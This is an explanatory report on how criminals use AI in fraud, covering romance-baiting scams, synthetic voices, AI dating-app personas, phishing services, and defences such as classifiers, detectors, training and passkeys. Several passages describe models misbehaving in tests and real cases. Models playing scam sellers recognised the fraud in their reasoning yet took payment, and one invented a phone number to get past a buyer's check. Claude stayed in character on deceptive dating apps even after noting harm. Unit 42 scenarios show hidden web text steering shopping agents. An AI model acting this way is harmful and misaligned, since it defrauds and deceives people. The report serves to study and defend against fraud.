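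AI companies offer developers filters that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues ran three of them on 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building. Ethical rules prevented them from sending real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write the conversations, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. For comparison, they ran the filters on 250 tax-scam conversations, 250 online-shopping-scam conversations and 250 ordinary chats. The table gives the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

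| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

None of the three filters recognized any of the 250 romance-baiting conversations as a scam, although OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them. The researchers read the conversations that the filters had flagged and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter had classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

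The OpenAI and Google filters look mainly for abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they missed a polite fraud. They missed the tax scams as well. Llama Guard's result is more informative because that filter does catch fraud when the messages contain threats or demands for money. Romance-baiting messages contain neither during the first two stages. The filters checked each message separately, and a question about someone's day or a story about a difficult childhood is harmless alone. A seven-day conversation with 30 to 50 turns a day gave each filter at least 210 turns to check, but no single message contained anything to flag.

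Reading the whole conversation at once should work better, since quick intimacy followed by talk of investing is a recognisable pattern. But if a senior scammer takes over to ask for the money, the company whose model wrote the earlier messages may never see that request, and the part it does see might look like two people becoming friends.

### Phone calls and synthetic voices

The victim of a text scam may ask to talk, which could expose the scammer. Scam compounds already use synthetic faces or voices to deal with this. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders in Gressel and colleagues' later interviews reported them, typically in a short video call where software put the persona's face over the scammer's. The fake only has to be convincing for a few minutes, because the rest of the relationship takes place in text.

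Other phone scams take place entirely within the call, and researchers have shown that AI agents can conduct these too. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites a 2024 project by Fang, Bowman and Kang in which voice agents carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Another system, ViKing, connected a language model to speech software and a phone line. According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), it got people to reveal sensitive information "at substantial rates" in controlled experiments.

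Bhatti and colleagues tested whether people can tell AI voices from human ones. They wrote four openings for scam calls, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds, about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. They recorded these with two AI voices and two American men, in calm and urgent versions, which made 16 clips. Twenty-two listeners labelled each clip as human or AI.

Listeners correctly identified voices as AI or human 37.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, and many were fairly confident in their wrong answers. They treated pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both AI and human speakers. An amateur reading scripted hesitations may well sound less natural than good speech software,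 which could explain the below-chance score.

The exact percentage is unreliable because the study used only two voices of each kind, and a different pair of human readers might have changed it considerably. The general finding is more secure, since Bhatti and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people also did badly at spotting synthetic speech. They also cite research showing that people often go along with a scam call even after voicing suspicion, so getting better at spotting synthetic speech would offer only limited protection.

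The AI voices in this experiment were stock voices from a commercial service, so the 37.5% figure doesn't show how often a cloned voice, which imitates a particular person, would succeed. Someone who gets a call that sounds like a distressed relative has to decide whether it is really that relative, and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic. Knowing the relative's voice well should help, but panic and a poor phone line could make it harder to judge.

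### Whether AI is now cheaper than forced labour

Two tests published in late 2026 suggest that cost, which insiders had named as the main obstacle to automating scams, no longer protects people much. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) gave 19 models ten attempts each at a complete romance scam in a simulated online world with a dating site, a social network and email. An attempt succeeded if the agent emailed the target to ask for a bank transfer. The researchers estimate that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, would cut the cost of these scams by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres.

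According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), only 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all by open models, at an average cost of about $0.20 each. The smallest models could not complete the whole sequence, and the leading closed models generally stopped before asking for money. A real scam would cost much more than $0.20, because the simulated targets always complied, while real people hesitate, disappear for days and want to chat for weeks.

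Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, tested a much shorter fraud. Ten current models each played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for the delivery fee in advance, while another copy of the same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Squire had instructed the buyers to want the furniture, so this rate does not predict how often people would pay. The seller's costs are more useful, at less than half a cent per payment for four of the models and about 13 cents for the most expensive, Claude Opus 5.5.

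As a rough comparison, a worker like Koorimannil would cost $27 for a 12-hour shift at $2.25 an hour, the world average wage that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing. If the worker splits the shift among 100 people, each gets about seven minutes and costs 27 cents. One of the cheap models costs under half a cent for about three replies, so 27 cents would buy at least 160. Replies in a long relationship cost more, because the model has to process the earlier conversation or a summary of it each time. If that made each reply ten times as expensive, 27 cents would still buy 16, about as many as a worker could write in seven minutes.

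By this estimate, AI now costs between a tenth as much as a worker and the same amount. The real cost of forced labour is uncertain, because trafficked workers may receive far less than $2.25 an hour, but syndicates also pay to recruit, house and guard them. A syndicate might switch to AI even if it saves no money, because the police can find a compound full of people more easily than a rented server.

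The two tests gave different results on whether the best closed models would cooperate. In the romance simulation, they mostly did not. In Squire's test, Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 conversations and Opus 5.5 usually let the buyer pay on delivery, but GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took the money in 90 of 120 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78. Squire's instructions never used the word "scam", and delivery fees are ordinary, which may be why those two models cooperated.

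The trust-building stage of a romance scam looks even more innocent. A syndicate that uses a closed model only for friendly conversation, and leaves requests for money to its senior staff, never has to ask the model for anything it is likely to refuse. The refusals in the romance simulation are therefore good evidence that a closed model would not carry out an entire scam, but weak evidence that it would not handle the friendly conversation under the division of labour that scam compounds already use. Under that arrangement, the number of experienced staff available to get money from victims would limit a syndicate's growth, rather than the number of people it can force to type messages.

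## What criminals have been found doing with AI

Outsiders learn about criminals' use of AI mostly from AI developers, which can read what their customers typed, and from security companies, which see the attacks that reach their clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they do not represent ordinary misuse. The criminals in its fraud cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of its model Claude, not the stronger Fable and Mythos.

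### Dating apps staffed mostly by AI

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human, but Claude wrote for about three in four profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people.

Users could send a limited number of messages before they had to buy more with in-app coins, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going. It did not need a fake investment, and each victim probably lost much less than in a romance-baiting scam.

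The personas ran without a person checking each message. They were instructed to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. The studio also paid real people for each message, video call and social media follow, because a few real faces made the rest of the app believable. These workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

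Matching Claude's daily output by hand would take roughly 100 scam-compound workers, if each wrote 16 messages every seven minutes, or about 1,650 in a 12-hour shift. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people on such work. The studio therefore avoided paying a large staff, but did no more than a syndicate can already do by hand.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed that the user had been promised a human. Content filters had the same difficulty with romance-baiting conversations. In a few cases Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character.

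Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost. The 25,000 people all talked with a persona, but some may never have bought a coin.

### Scam operations that use ChatGPT

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes "Date Bait", a partly automated scam it found targeting Indonesian men. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a dating and escort service. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

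There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both wrote to the man. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called their last and largest demand the "kill", and used ChatGPT to write daily reports with an estimated kill value for each victim. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, which appears to be a mistake.

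OpenAI thinks the scam likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers appear from their own messages to have taken in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

A second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre, offered to recover the losses, and asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and imitate a lawyer's style, but also to make fake bar association cards. OpenAI could not confirm the losses here either, but the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public warnings, which are outside evidence that the scam was reaching people.

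A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to another Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the scammers used ChatGPT to help create personas, translate chats and forge documents. They may have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom, by the scammers' own account, lost thousands of dollars. The network's managers also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The network was still advertising for "chatters", with flights and meals included, so it had evidently not handed the chatting over to AI.

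The use of ChatGPT in scams extends beyond Cambodia. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Myanmar and Nigeria as well.

Other criminals have sold AI help to scammers. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a Telegram bot that wrote replies for romance scams and offered Claude as its "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. These were customers, not victims, and Anthropic does not show how many of them defrauded anyone. Customers still had to find a target, pass on the messages and ask for the money, whereas in the dating apps of 2026 Claude talked to the target directly.

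### Stolen cards, identities and personal data

Fraudsters also need supplies, such as card numbers, verified accounts and information about likely victims. Anthropic's two reports include five cases of criminals who used AI to produce or sell them.

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim profiles (2025) | Sorted data stolen from infected computers and built profiles of the owners from their browsing | Obtained the data and showed off the method on a Russian-language forum | None |
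| Card store (2025) | Wrote software that checked stolen cards in bulk through three outside services | Ran an invitation-only shop for the cards | No count of cards or losses |
| Synthetic identities (2025) | Helped build parts of a service selling false identities | Launched and ran the service | None |
| Card store (2026) | Helped develop a shop that listed cardholders' details with a map of their addresses | Stole data and ran the shop, which posed as a French police website | No sales figures |
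| Account factory (2026) | Formed part of a system in which bots opened accounts at marketplaces and exchanges and passed their identity checks | Kept the accounts for later use | No count of accounts |

The entry on synthetic identities has only one sentence of its own, because the details below it are copied from the entry on the 2025 card store. The criminals behind both card stores used Claude for programming. This made the stores cheaper to build and maintain, but the criminals still needed stolen cards to sell and customers to buy them. The 2026 store belonged to a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding ransoms. In one break-in, the group took millions of card records from a technology provider.

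Criminals have also defrauded people trying to buy access to AI. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model, along with software that stole their login details.

### Phishing as a service

A phishing service rents out what a criminal needs for a campaign, such as web pages, hosting and software that collects stolen logins. The security company Barracuda found that the number of known phishing kits doubled in 2025 and that 90% of high-volume campaigns used one, according to ITPro's *Phishing kits soared in popularity last year*. These services let people with little technical skill run large campaigns, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

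One service, EvilTokens, has AI features and specialises in device-code phishing. This technique abuses a login method for devices such as smart TVs, on which typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters on a phone or computer to approve the login. In the fraud, the criminal starts a login and gets the victim to enter the code. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real website, so checking that the login page is genuine doesn't help. Once the victim has also passed any second security check, the criminal gets into the account.

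Device-code phishing rose by 1,380% from July–December 2025 to January–April 2026, according to *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* by the security company Huntress. The first period is six months long and the second is four, so the monthly rate rose about 22-fold if Huntress compared raw totals, or about 15-fold if it had already adjusted for the difference in length. Huntress' marketing page *A Defender's Checklist Against AI-Powered Phishing* wrongly calls the same figure "year-over-year", though the two periods are consecutive.

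Other companies also saw rapid growth, but from a low base. Push Security found that the number of device-code phishing pages had increased about 37.5 times by early 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026). Microsoft wrote that in the first quarter the technique was "not yet at the scale" of the main trends in email attacks.

The evidence that AI wrote the messages is weaker. Huntress found no two identical messages in one wave of attacks with 344 victim organisations, and Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported that Huntress took this as a sign of generative AI. But an ordinary script can also make every message different. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a campaign on 1 June that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script inserted details such as the recipient's address and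 the name of the executive being impersonated, and Microsoft doesn't mention AI. Messages that also differed in wording and argument would be better evidence of a language model.

Microsoft also studied a campaign linked to EvilTokens. It states that the criminals used generative AI to tailor emails to each victim's job, with subjects such as invoices and requests for bids. However, a security company normally sees only the finished email, not the tool that wrote it. Microsoft attributes the campaign's unusually high success rate to automation, including software that created login codes on demand so that they didn't expire too early, which can be done without a language model.

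Once inside, the attackers used software to pick out people in financial and executive roles, then searched their email for invoices and bank transfer details. Microsoft calls the attackers "hands-on", so humans probably did some of this work. Neither Microsoft nor Huntress gives a figure for money stolen.

Google's researchers have found criminals relying on existing AI products too. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets and manipulating people. One case was COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange and was probably built with the AI coding tool Lovable, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Another was Xanthorox, which was advertised as a custom AI for crime but ran on existing models, including commercial ones. The developers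 of those models may therefore have been able to see some of its use.

### When the buyer is the fraudster

Dishonest buyers could also use purchasing agents. A thief with many stolen card numbers has to use each one before its owner or bank notices, and every purchase takes time. An agent could choose goods and fill in forms at many shops at once. Shops have long tried to block bots, but those that want to sell to customers' agents have to let some in, and a thief's agent may look just like an honest customer's.

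Gift cards suit this kind of fraud because they arrive by email and are easy to resell. Agents could also help with returns fraud, in which a buyer gets a refund for goods they never sent back. This takes a lot of form-filling and correspondence, which an agent could do for hundreds of orders.

Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two invented scenarios in which hidden text on a web page manipulates an AI agent. Staff at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote them with help from language models. In the first, text on a coupon site makes an honest buyer's agent add a gift card for a thief to the order. In the second, text on a product page makes an agent claim a refund without proof that the item was returned. Unit 42 imagines a gang filing 10,000 such claims in an hour. That would work only against a shop that pays refunds without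 checking the agent's claim, and a shop could prevent it by waiting until the delivery company has scanned the returned parcel.

In the documented cases, criminals used AI before and after a purchase, but no agent did the shopping. Anthropic found criminals using AI to check stolen cards, sell them and open marketplace accounts. Unit 42 cites a press report that criminals already use AI-generated images to support false refund claims.

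### What the companies can and cannot see

AI developers know that a criminal used their model because they have the conversations, but they usually do not know what happened to the victims. OpenAI's estimates of harm rely mainly on what scammers typed into ChatGPT, and a scammer reporting to a boss has reason to exaggerate. Security companies see which organisations an attack reached, but often have to guess whether AI was involved.

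Each developer also sees only its own customers. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, so no company could see the whole operation until they shared information. Criminals who run an open model on their own computers have no account for a developer to inspect. If developers get better at catching fraud, more of it may move to open models, and their reports could then show a decline even though total fraud has not fallen.

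Commercial interests affect which figures get attention. Huntress, Barracuda, Microsoft and CrowdStrike all sell protection against the attacks they count. CrowdStrike found an 89% increase in attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. That figure doesn't show what share of all attacks these were, and some of the increase could come from analysts getting better at recognising AI.

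OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products do more good than harm, has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This figure doesn't measure harm prevented or caused. One scammer's session can lead to many victims, while many people who ask about a suspicious message would have ignored it anyway. The figure also excludes scams that OpenAI fails to recognise.

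### How much AI adds to fraud

The share of fraud that involves AI depends on what counts as involvement. If translating a message with ChatGPT counts, most fraud from the Southeast Asian compounds probably qualifies, because workers there routinely use it. If AI has to conduct the deception itself, the few clear cases are the dating apps and the receptionist chatbot in "Date Bait". The FBI's figure of about 4% of reported losses fits neither definition, because it depends on whether victims noticed the AI.

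Total phishing volumes show little sign of an AI-driven surge. Microsoft detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April 2026 and 2.4 billion in June, but the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of phishing websites rose. In business email compromise, between 87% and 92% of the opening messages that Microsoft saw were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?" Criminals don't need a language model to write these messages, although they might use one to handle the replies.

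Many of these frauds would have happened without AI, so even if a large share of them involved it, that would not prove that AI makes much difference. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that criminals kept adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not seem to be the decisive factor in the operations it had studied. In "Date Bait", for example, the scammers appear to have found many of their victims through targeted ads.

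Microsoft disrupted a phishing service called Tycoon2FA in March 2026. By June, the phishing linked to it had fallen to 1.2 million messages a month, from an average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025. No other service took its place at a similar scale. Its customers could still use a model to write their emails, but this evidently didn't replace the technical infrastructure they had been renting.

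The best evidence for a larger effect comes from criminals using AI for work they previously lacked the skills or staff to do. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Koreans who fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies and used Claude to keep them. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it, whereas earlier workers in such schemes had needed extensive training. The dating-app studio had Claude do the work of about 100 people. Anthropic expects lower labour costs to make less profitable targets worth pursuing, which would add victims without making any single scam more persuasive. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift towards "industrial-scale application of generative models", but it was referring to attackers of all kinds, including government hackers.

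Current evidence suggests that AI mainly makes fraud cheaper. It saves criminals the most money when their main expense is talking to victims or programming, and much less when they depend on advertising, rented infrastructure or money laundering.

None of the frauds described here ran without human direction. The dating-app network came closest, because AI handled whole conversations on its own, but people designed the apps, hired the workers and collected the money. The most automated phishing in Anthropic's 2026 report was carried out for espionage by a group that Anthropic links to Russia. The group's AI workflows registered web addresses, sent the emails and checked for successful break-ins, while the human operator mainly stepped in to adjust them.

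Across the hacking cases in that report, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also found that more autonomy did not always mean more harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Models can now get further alone than these cases suggest. Some open models did so in the simulated romance scams in *Cheap Date?*. A criminal would still need an account to receive the money and a way to launder it, and may have good reason not to leave either to an AI agent.

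## Protecting people from AI-written fraud

Several organisations, and the person targeted, have a chance to stop a scam before it costs anyone money. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with it, an email provider can filter the message, the recipient can ignore the message, and a bank can hold the payment.

### How often models refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which works fairly well when the request is openly criminal. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested six chatbots in 2025. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused when a request made clear that the aim was to defraud elderly people. Grok wrote the email but warned against using it in the real world. By November 2026, a newer version, Grok 4.7, was the only one of ten models to refuse every time in Squire's test of a delivery-fee scam, so refusal results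 can go out of date quickly.

Models have more difficulty judging requests that could be innocent. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) asked 40 coding agents to copy a real website from a picture, using five versions of the request. The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused. Elsewhere it states that no model refused, but Opus 4.5 produced almost no output, which fits a refusal. So few refusals are unsurprising, because the requests were not openly criminal and web developers routinely copy page layouts.

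Many of the other agents failed because they lacked the skill. Of the 37 models in the results table, 21 produced at least one working website. Few of the copies looked much like the original, apart from those by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and they are better at programming, so lack of skill will protect people less than it did.

Refusals are also an incomplete measure of safety. Squire recorded what happened to the buyer's money in 120 conversations per model:

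| Model playing the seller | Refused | Warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took money in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | 0 | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 99 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides reached no agreement. Kimi K3 refused three times as often as Opus 5.5 but also took the money four times as often. The other four models, DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen, refused in one of 480 conversations and took the money in 387.

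Models acting as sellers showed in their reasoning or messages that they recognised the scam in 472 conversations, but still took the money in 133 of them. Some reasoned that they personally intended to deliver the furniture, which a model cannot do. Recognising the scam did help. Among sellers that went along with the task, those that had recognised the scam got paid in 48% of conversations, compared with 85% for those whose readable reasoning showed no sign that they recognised it.

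### Models that anyone can download

When criminals run an open model on their own computers, the only built-in protection is the refusal training it came with. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) tested eight such models on 800 requests for phishing material, 200 each for emails, websites, text messages and phone scripts. The share of email requests that produced something usable ranged from 4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for Vicuna 13B, and averaged 61%. These are small, old models, but a criminal can keep using an old model for as long as it works.

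Five of the eight models had also classified requests as phishing or legitimate, and each missed at most 4% of the phishing. Gemma 2 27B missed about 1%, yet wrote usable phishing emails for 45.5% of the requests it received. The classification results somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because most of the labels used to score them came from a majority vote of the same five models. But this is far too small an effect to explain the gap between Gemma's two figures.

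Mishra and colleagues propose a separate filter that checks each request before it reaches the model. Their best filter classified 98.27% of requests correctly. But GPT-4o mini had written the requests for phishing emails, websites and text messages, while Grok had written the legitimate requests, so the filter may partly have learned to tell the two models' styles apart. A company that offers an open model to staff or customers could still use such a filter, but a criminal running the model at home would leave it out.

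### Classifiers and account bans

Companies that host their own models can look for misuse that the model itself did not stop. In March 2025 Anthropic described automated screening tools, called classifiers, that check users' requests, as well as Claude's answers before or after delivery. Its investigators used other tools to summarise large numbers of conversations and find patterns across them. These patterns matter for detecting fraud because a single message often looks harmless, as in the romance-baiting conversations that content filters missed.

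Once investigators find an operation, they can ban its accounts and use what they learned to catch similar ones. After one hacking case in 2025, Anthropic built a classifier to detect that kind of attack and gave technical details to the authorities. The company banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to AI Productivity's *What Anthropic's Red Team Found Analyzing 832 Malicious AI Accounts*. The share it rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over that period. The total covers hacking of all kinds, and nobody outside the company can tell how many fraudsters it missed.

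A ban usually comes after some of the harm. The dating-app studio had talked with at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic examined. A banned criminal can also try to open another account, switch to another company's model or download an open one. Bans probably do more damage to an operation that depends on one company's best model than to one that only needs fluent text.

### Why AI-written email is harder to filter

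Email filters check where a message came from, whether its links lead to known malicious sites, and whether its text resembles earlier phishing. Language models mainly weaken the last check. They remove the spelling mistakes that once gave many scams away, and they can write a different email to each recipient, so one reported email is less useful for detecting the others.

The filter at TU Braunschweig flagged only one of the 3,949 test emails. The test was difficult because the links led to a harmless training platform that was unlikely to be on any list of malicious sites. Czybik and colleagues point out that the senders' names would have exposed the campaign once someone noticed the pattern. Real criminals who reuse names, web addresses or servers leave similar traces, even if the text of their emails is original.

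*SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing detectors on both human-written and model-written messages. Nine did worse on the model-written ones. The detector that did best on human-written messages scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on the model-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The two sets of messages came from different collections, so AI authorship may not account for the whole drop.

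Protecting people from AI-written fraud is difficult partly because honest people use language models too. Chen and colleagues scored messages for persuasive techniques such as friendliness and appeals to authority. In human-written email, these techniques were more common in phishing than in legitimate messages. The difference mostly disappeared in model-written email, because models made legitimate messages more persuasive as well.

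Overt warning signs still helped detectors catch phishing, and some detectors find very little to flag in a calm message such as a conference invitation. The researchers compared two of the best detectors by examining phishing that one caught and the other missed. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed phishing than in phishing that both caught, depending on which model wrote the messages.

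### Language models as phishing detectors

A language model can also read incoming mail and judge whether it looks suspicious. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. GPT-4o caught between 2% and 69%, depending on the type of email, and only 15% of the AI-written emails aimed at real volunteers. Both models date from 2024, but the large difference between them is a good reason to test a model before relying on it to screen email.

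Claude caught 81% of ordinary phishing emails and all of those written by experts or by AI. Most of the test emails were AI-written, which raised its average. It raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate emails, but this is weak evidence of a low error rate, since a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of legitimate email could still make no mistakes on so few. Checking 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, so price is not much of an obstacle for a business.

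*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection* (2025) compared seven language models with older deep-learning detectors on 19,131 phishing sites and 243 legitimate ones. The language models caught more of the phishing sites, but the older detectors wrongly flagged fewer legitimate ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

An email agent can open links or act on a message without asking, so a phishing email that deceives it may do damage before the user sees anything. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how an agent's standing instructions affect its judgement. He ran 11 models, each with ten sets of instructions, on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate synthetic emails. One older model, GPT-4o mini, missed under 1% of the phishing emails with one set of instructions and 97% with another. The instructions that produced the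 97% miss rate told it to work as an efficient assistant that avoids delays, which a business could easily do without thinking about security.

Telling models to be cautious did not solve the problem, because they also blocked more legitimate email. On average, the 11 models let through 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of legitimate email when instructed to put security first, compared with 55% and 26% when instructed to focus on efficiency.

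More specific instructions worked much better, at least on these emails. GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of phishing with 3.8% false alarms when Litvak told it to check whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same website. They matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, a higher share than in real life, where colleagues constantly share documents and meeting links hosted elsewhere. The model blocked 72% of 100 extra legitimate emails where the two did not match, and caught only 30% of 73 phishing emails where they did.

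Litvak concludes that better instructions alone are unlikely to fix this, and that agents need outside facts such as how old a web address is. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes one such agent, built by Nakano, Koide and Chiba, which collects a site's text, screenshots, address records and user reviews before deciding whether it is a scam. The paper reports that the agent was highly accurate in several languages. Such evidence is harder for criminals to fake than wording.

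### How many alarms would be false

Litvak's test used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, which no real inbox receives. Suppose an organisation gets 100,000 emails and one in 1,000 is phishing. A detector with GPT-4o mini's better result, 93.7% caught and 3.8% false alarms, would do the following:

| | Emails | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 3,796 | 96,104 |

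Only 94 of the 3,890 flagged emails, or 2.4%, would be phishing. Staff who spent a minute on each would need about 65 hours to find them. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *r* is the share of phishing that the detector catches, *f* is the share of legitimate email that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the share of all email that is phishing. In Litvak's test *b* was one half, so 96% of alarms were real. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and only the mix of email has changed.

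In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.8% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector is that good would require testing it on more than 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm. Heiding and colleagues had 18, the website comparison had 243 and Litvak had 1,000 in his main test, so none of these results shows that a model could safely block mail on its own. An email provider can reduce the damage by blocking only the clearest cases and putting a warning on the rest, but people will probably stop reading the warnings if 98% of them are wrong.

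### What awareness training achieves

Many employers teach staff to recognise phishing, then send test emails to see who clicks. Litvak cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis (2025), in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. A study that large would probably have detected a large benefit. Czybik and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed, since some other studies did find an effect.

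Click rates at TU Braunschweig, where the experiment took place, are weak evidence that phishing exercises help. In two exercises in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on password emails, while 4.1% clicked on a similar email in the later study. Staff may have learned something, or more of them may have been on holiday. Any lesson did not carry over well to the personalised emails; about 10% clicked on those.

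Training often teaches people to look for urgency and bad writing, but a good model can avoid both. In a follow-up survey at the university, people who had received personalised emails reported feeling little pressure to click, though only 19 people completed the survey. Training might still be worthwhile if it gets more people to report suspicious messages, which a study that counts only clicks would not measure.

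A fixed rule may help people more than practice at spotting fakes. One of Squire's simulated buyers had a rule against sending money to a stranger without some way to identify them. That buyer paid in advance in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three types of buyer. The rule failed when the seller supplied the proof. As the seller, Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. Although the buyers were simulated, the weakness is real, because a phone number proves something only if the buyer found it independently, for example on the back of a bank card.

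### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

Some people will click phishing links whatever their training, so the next defence is to limit the damage from a click. Czybik and colleagues recommend restricting what each account can reach and requiring a second login step. That step can still fail if it is a code sent by text message, because a person can type the code into a fake page and the criminal can immediately enter it on the real one.

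A passkey removes the secret that a person could give away. It works as follows:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates a pair of linked keys for that website. The private key stays on the device or in the user's encrypted password manager, and the website gets the public key.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the page and looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
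4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the random number together with a record of the address.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key. The signature is useless for any later login, because the random number will be different.

A passkey doesn't work on a fake page, even if it looks identical to the bank's, because the page's address is different and the browser finds no passkey to offer. The user doesn't have to notice the fake, so the defence works however convincing the email was. Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes had stopped 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks on its accounts, while security keys, small devices that work on the same principle, had stopped all of them.

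Passkeys don't stop every attack. If a website still accepts a password as a fallback, a criminal can ask the victim for that instead. Device-code phishing also gets past passkeys, because the victim is on Microsoft's real website when approving the criminal's login. An organisation can switch off device-code login if it has no smart TVs or similar devices to connect. No login method protects someone who trusts a scammer and makes the payment personally, which is how victims lose the most money.

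### Controls at banks and phone companies

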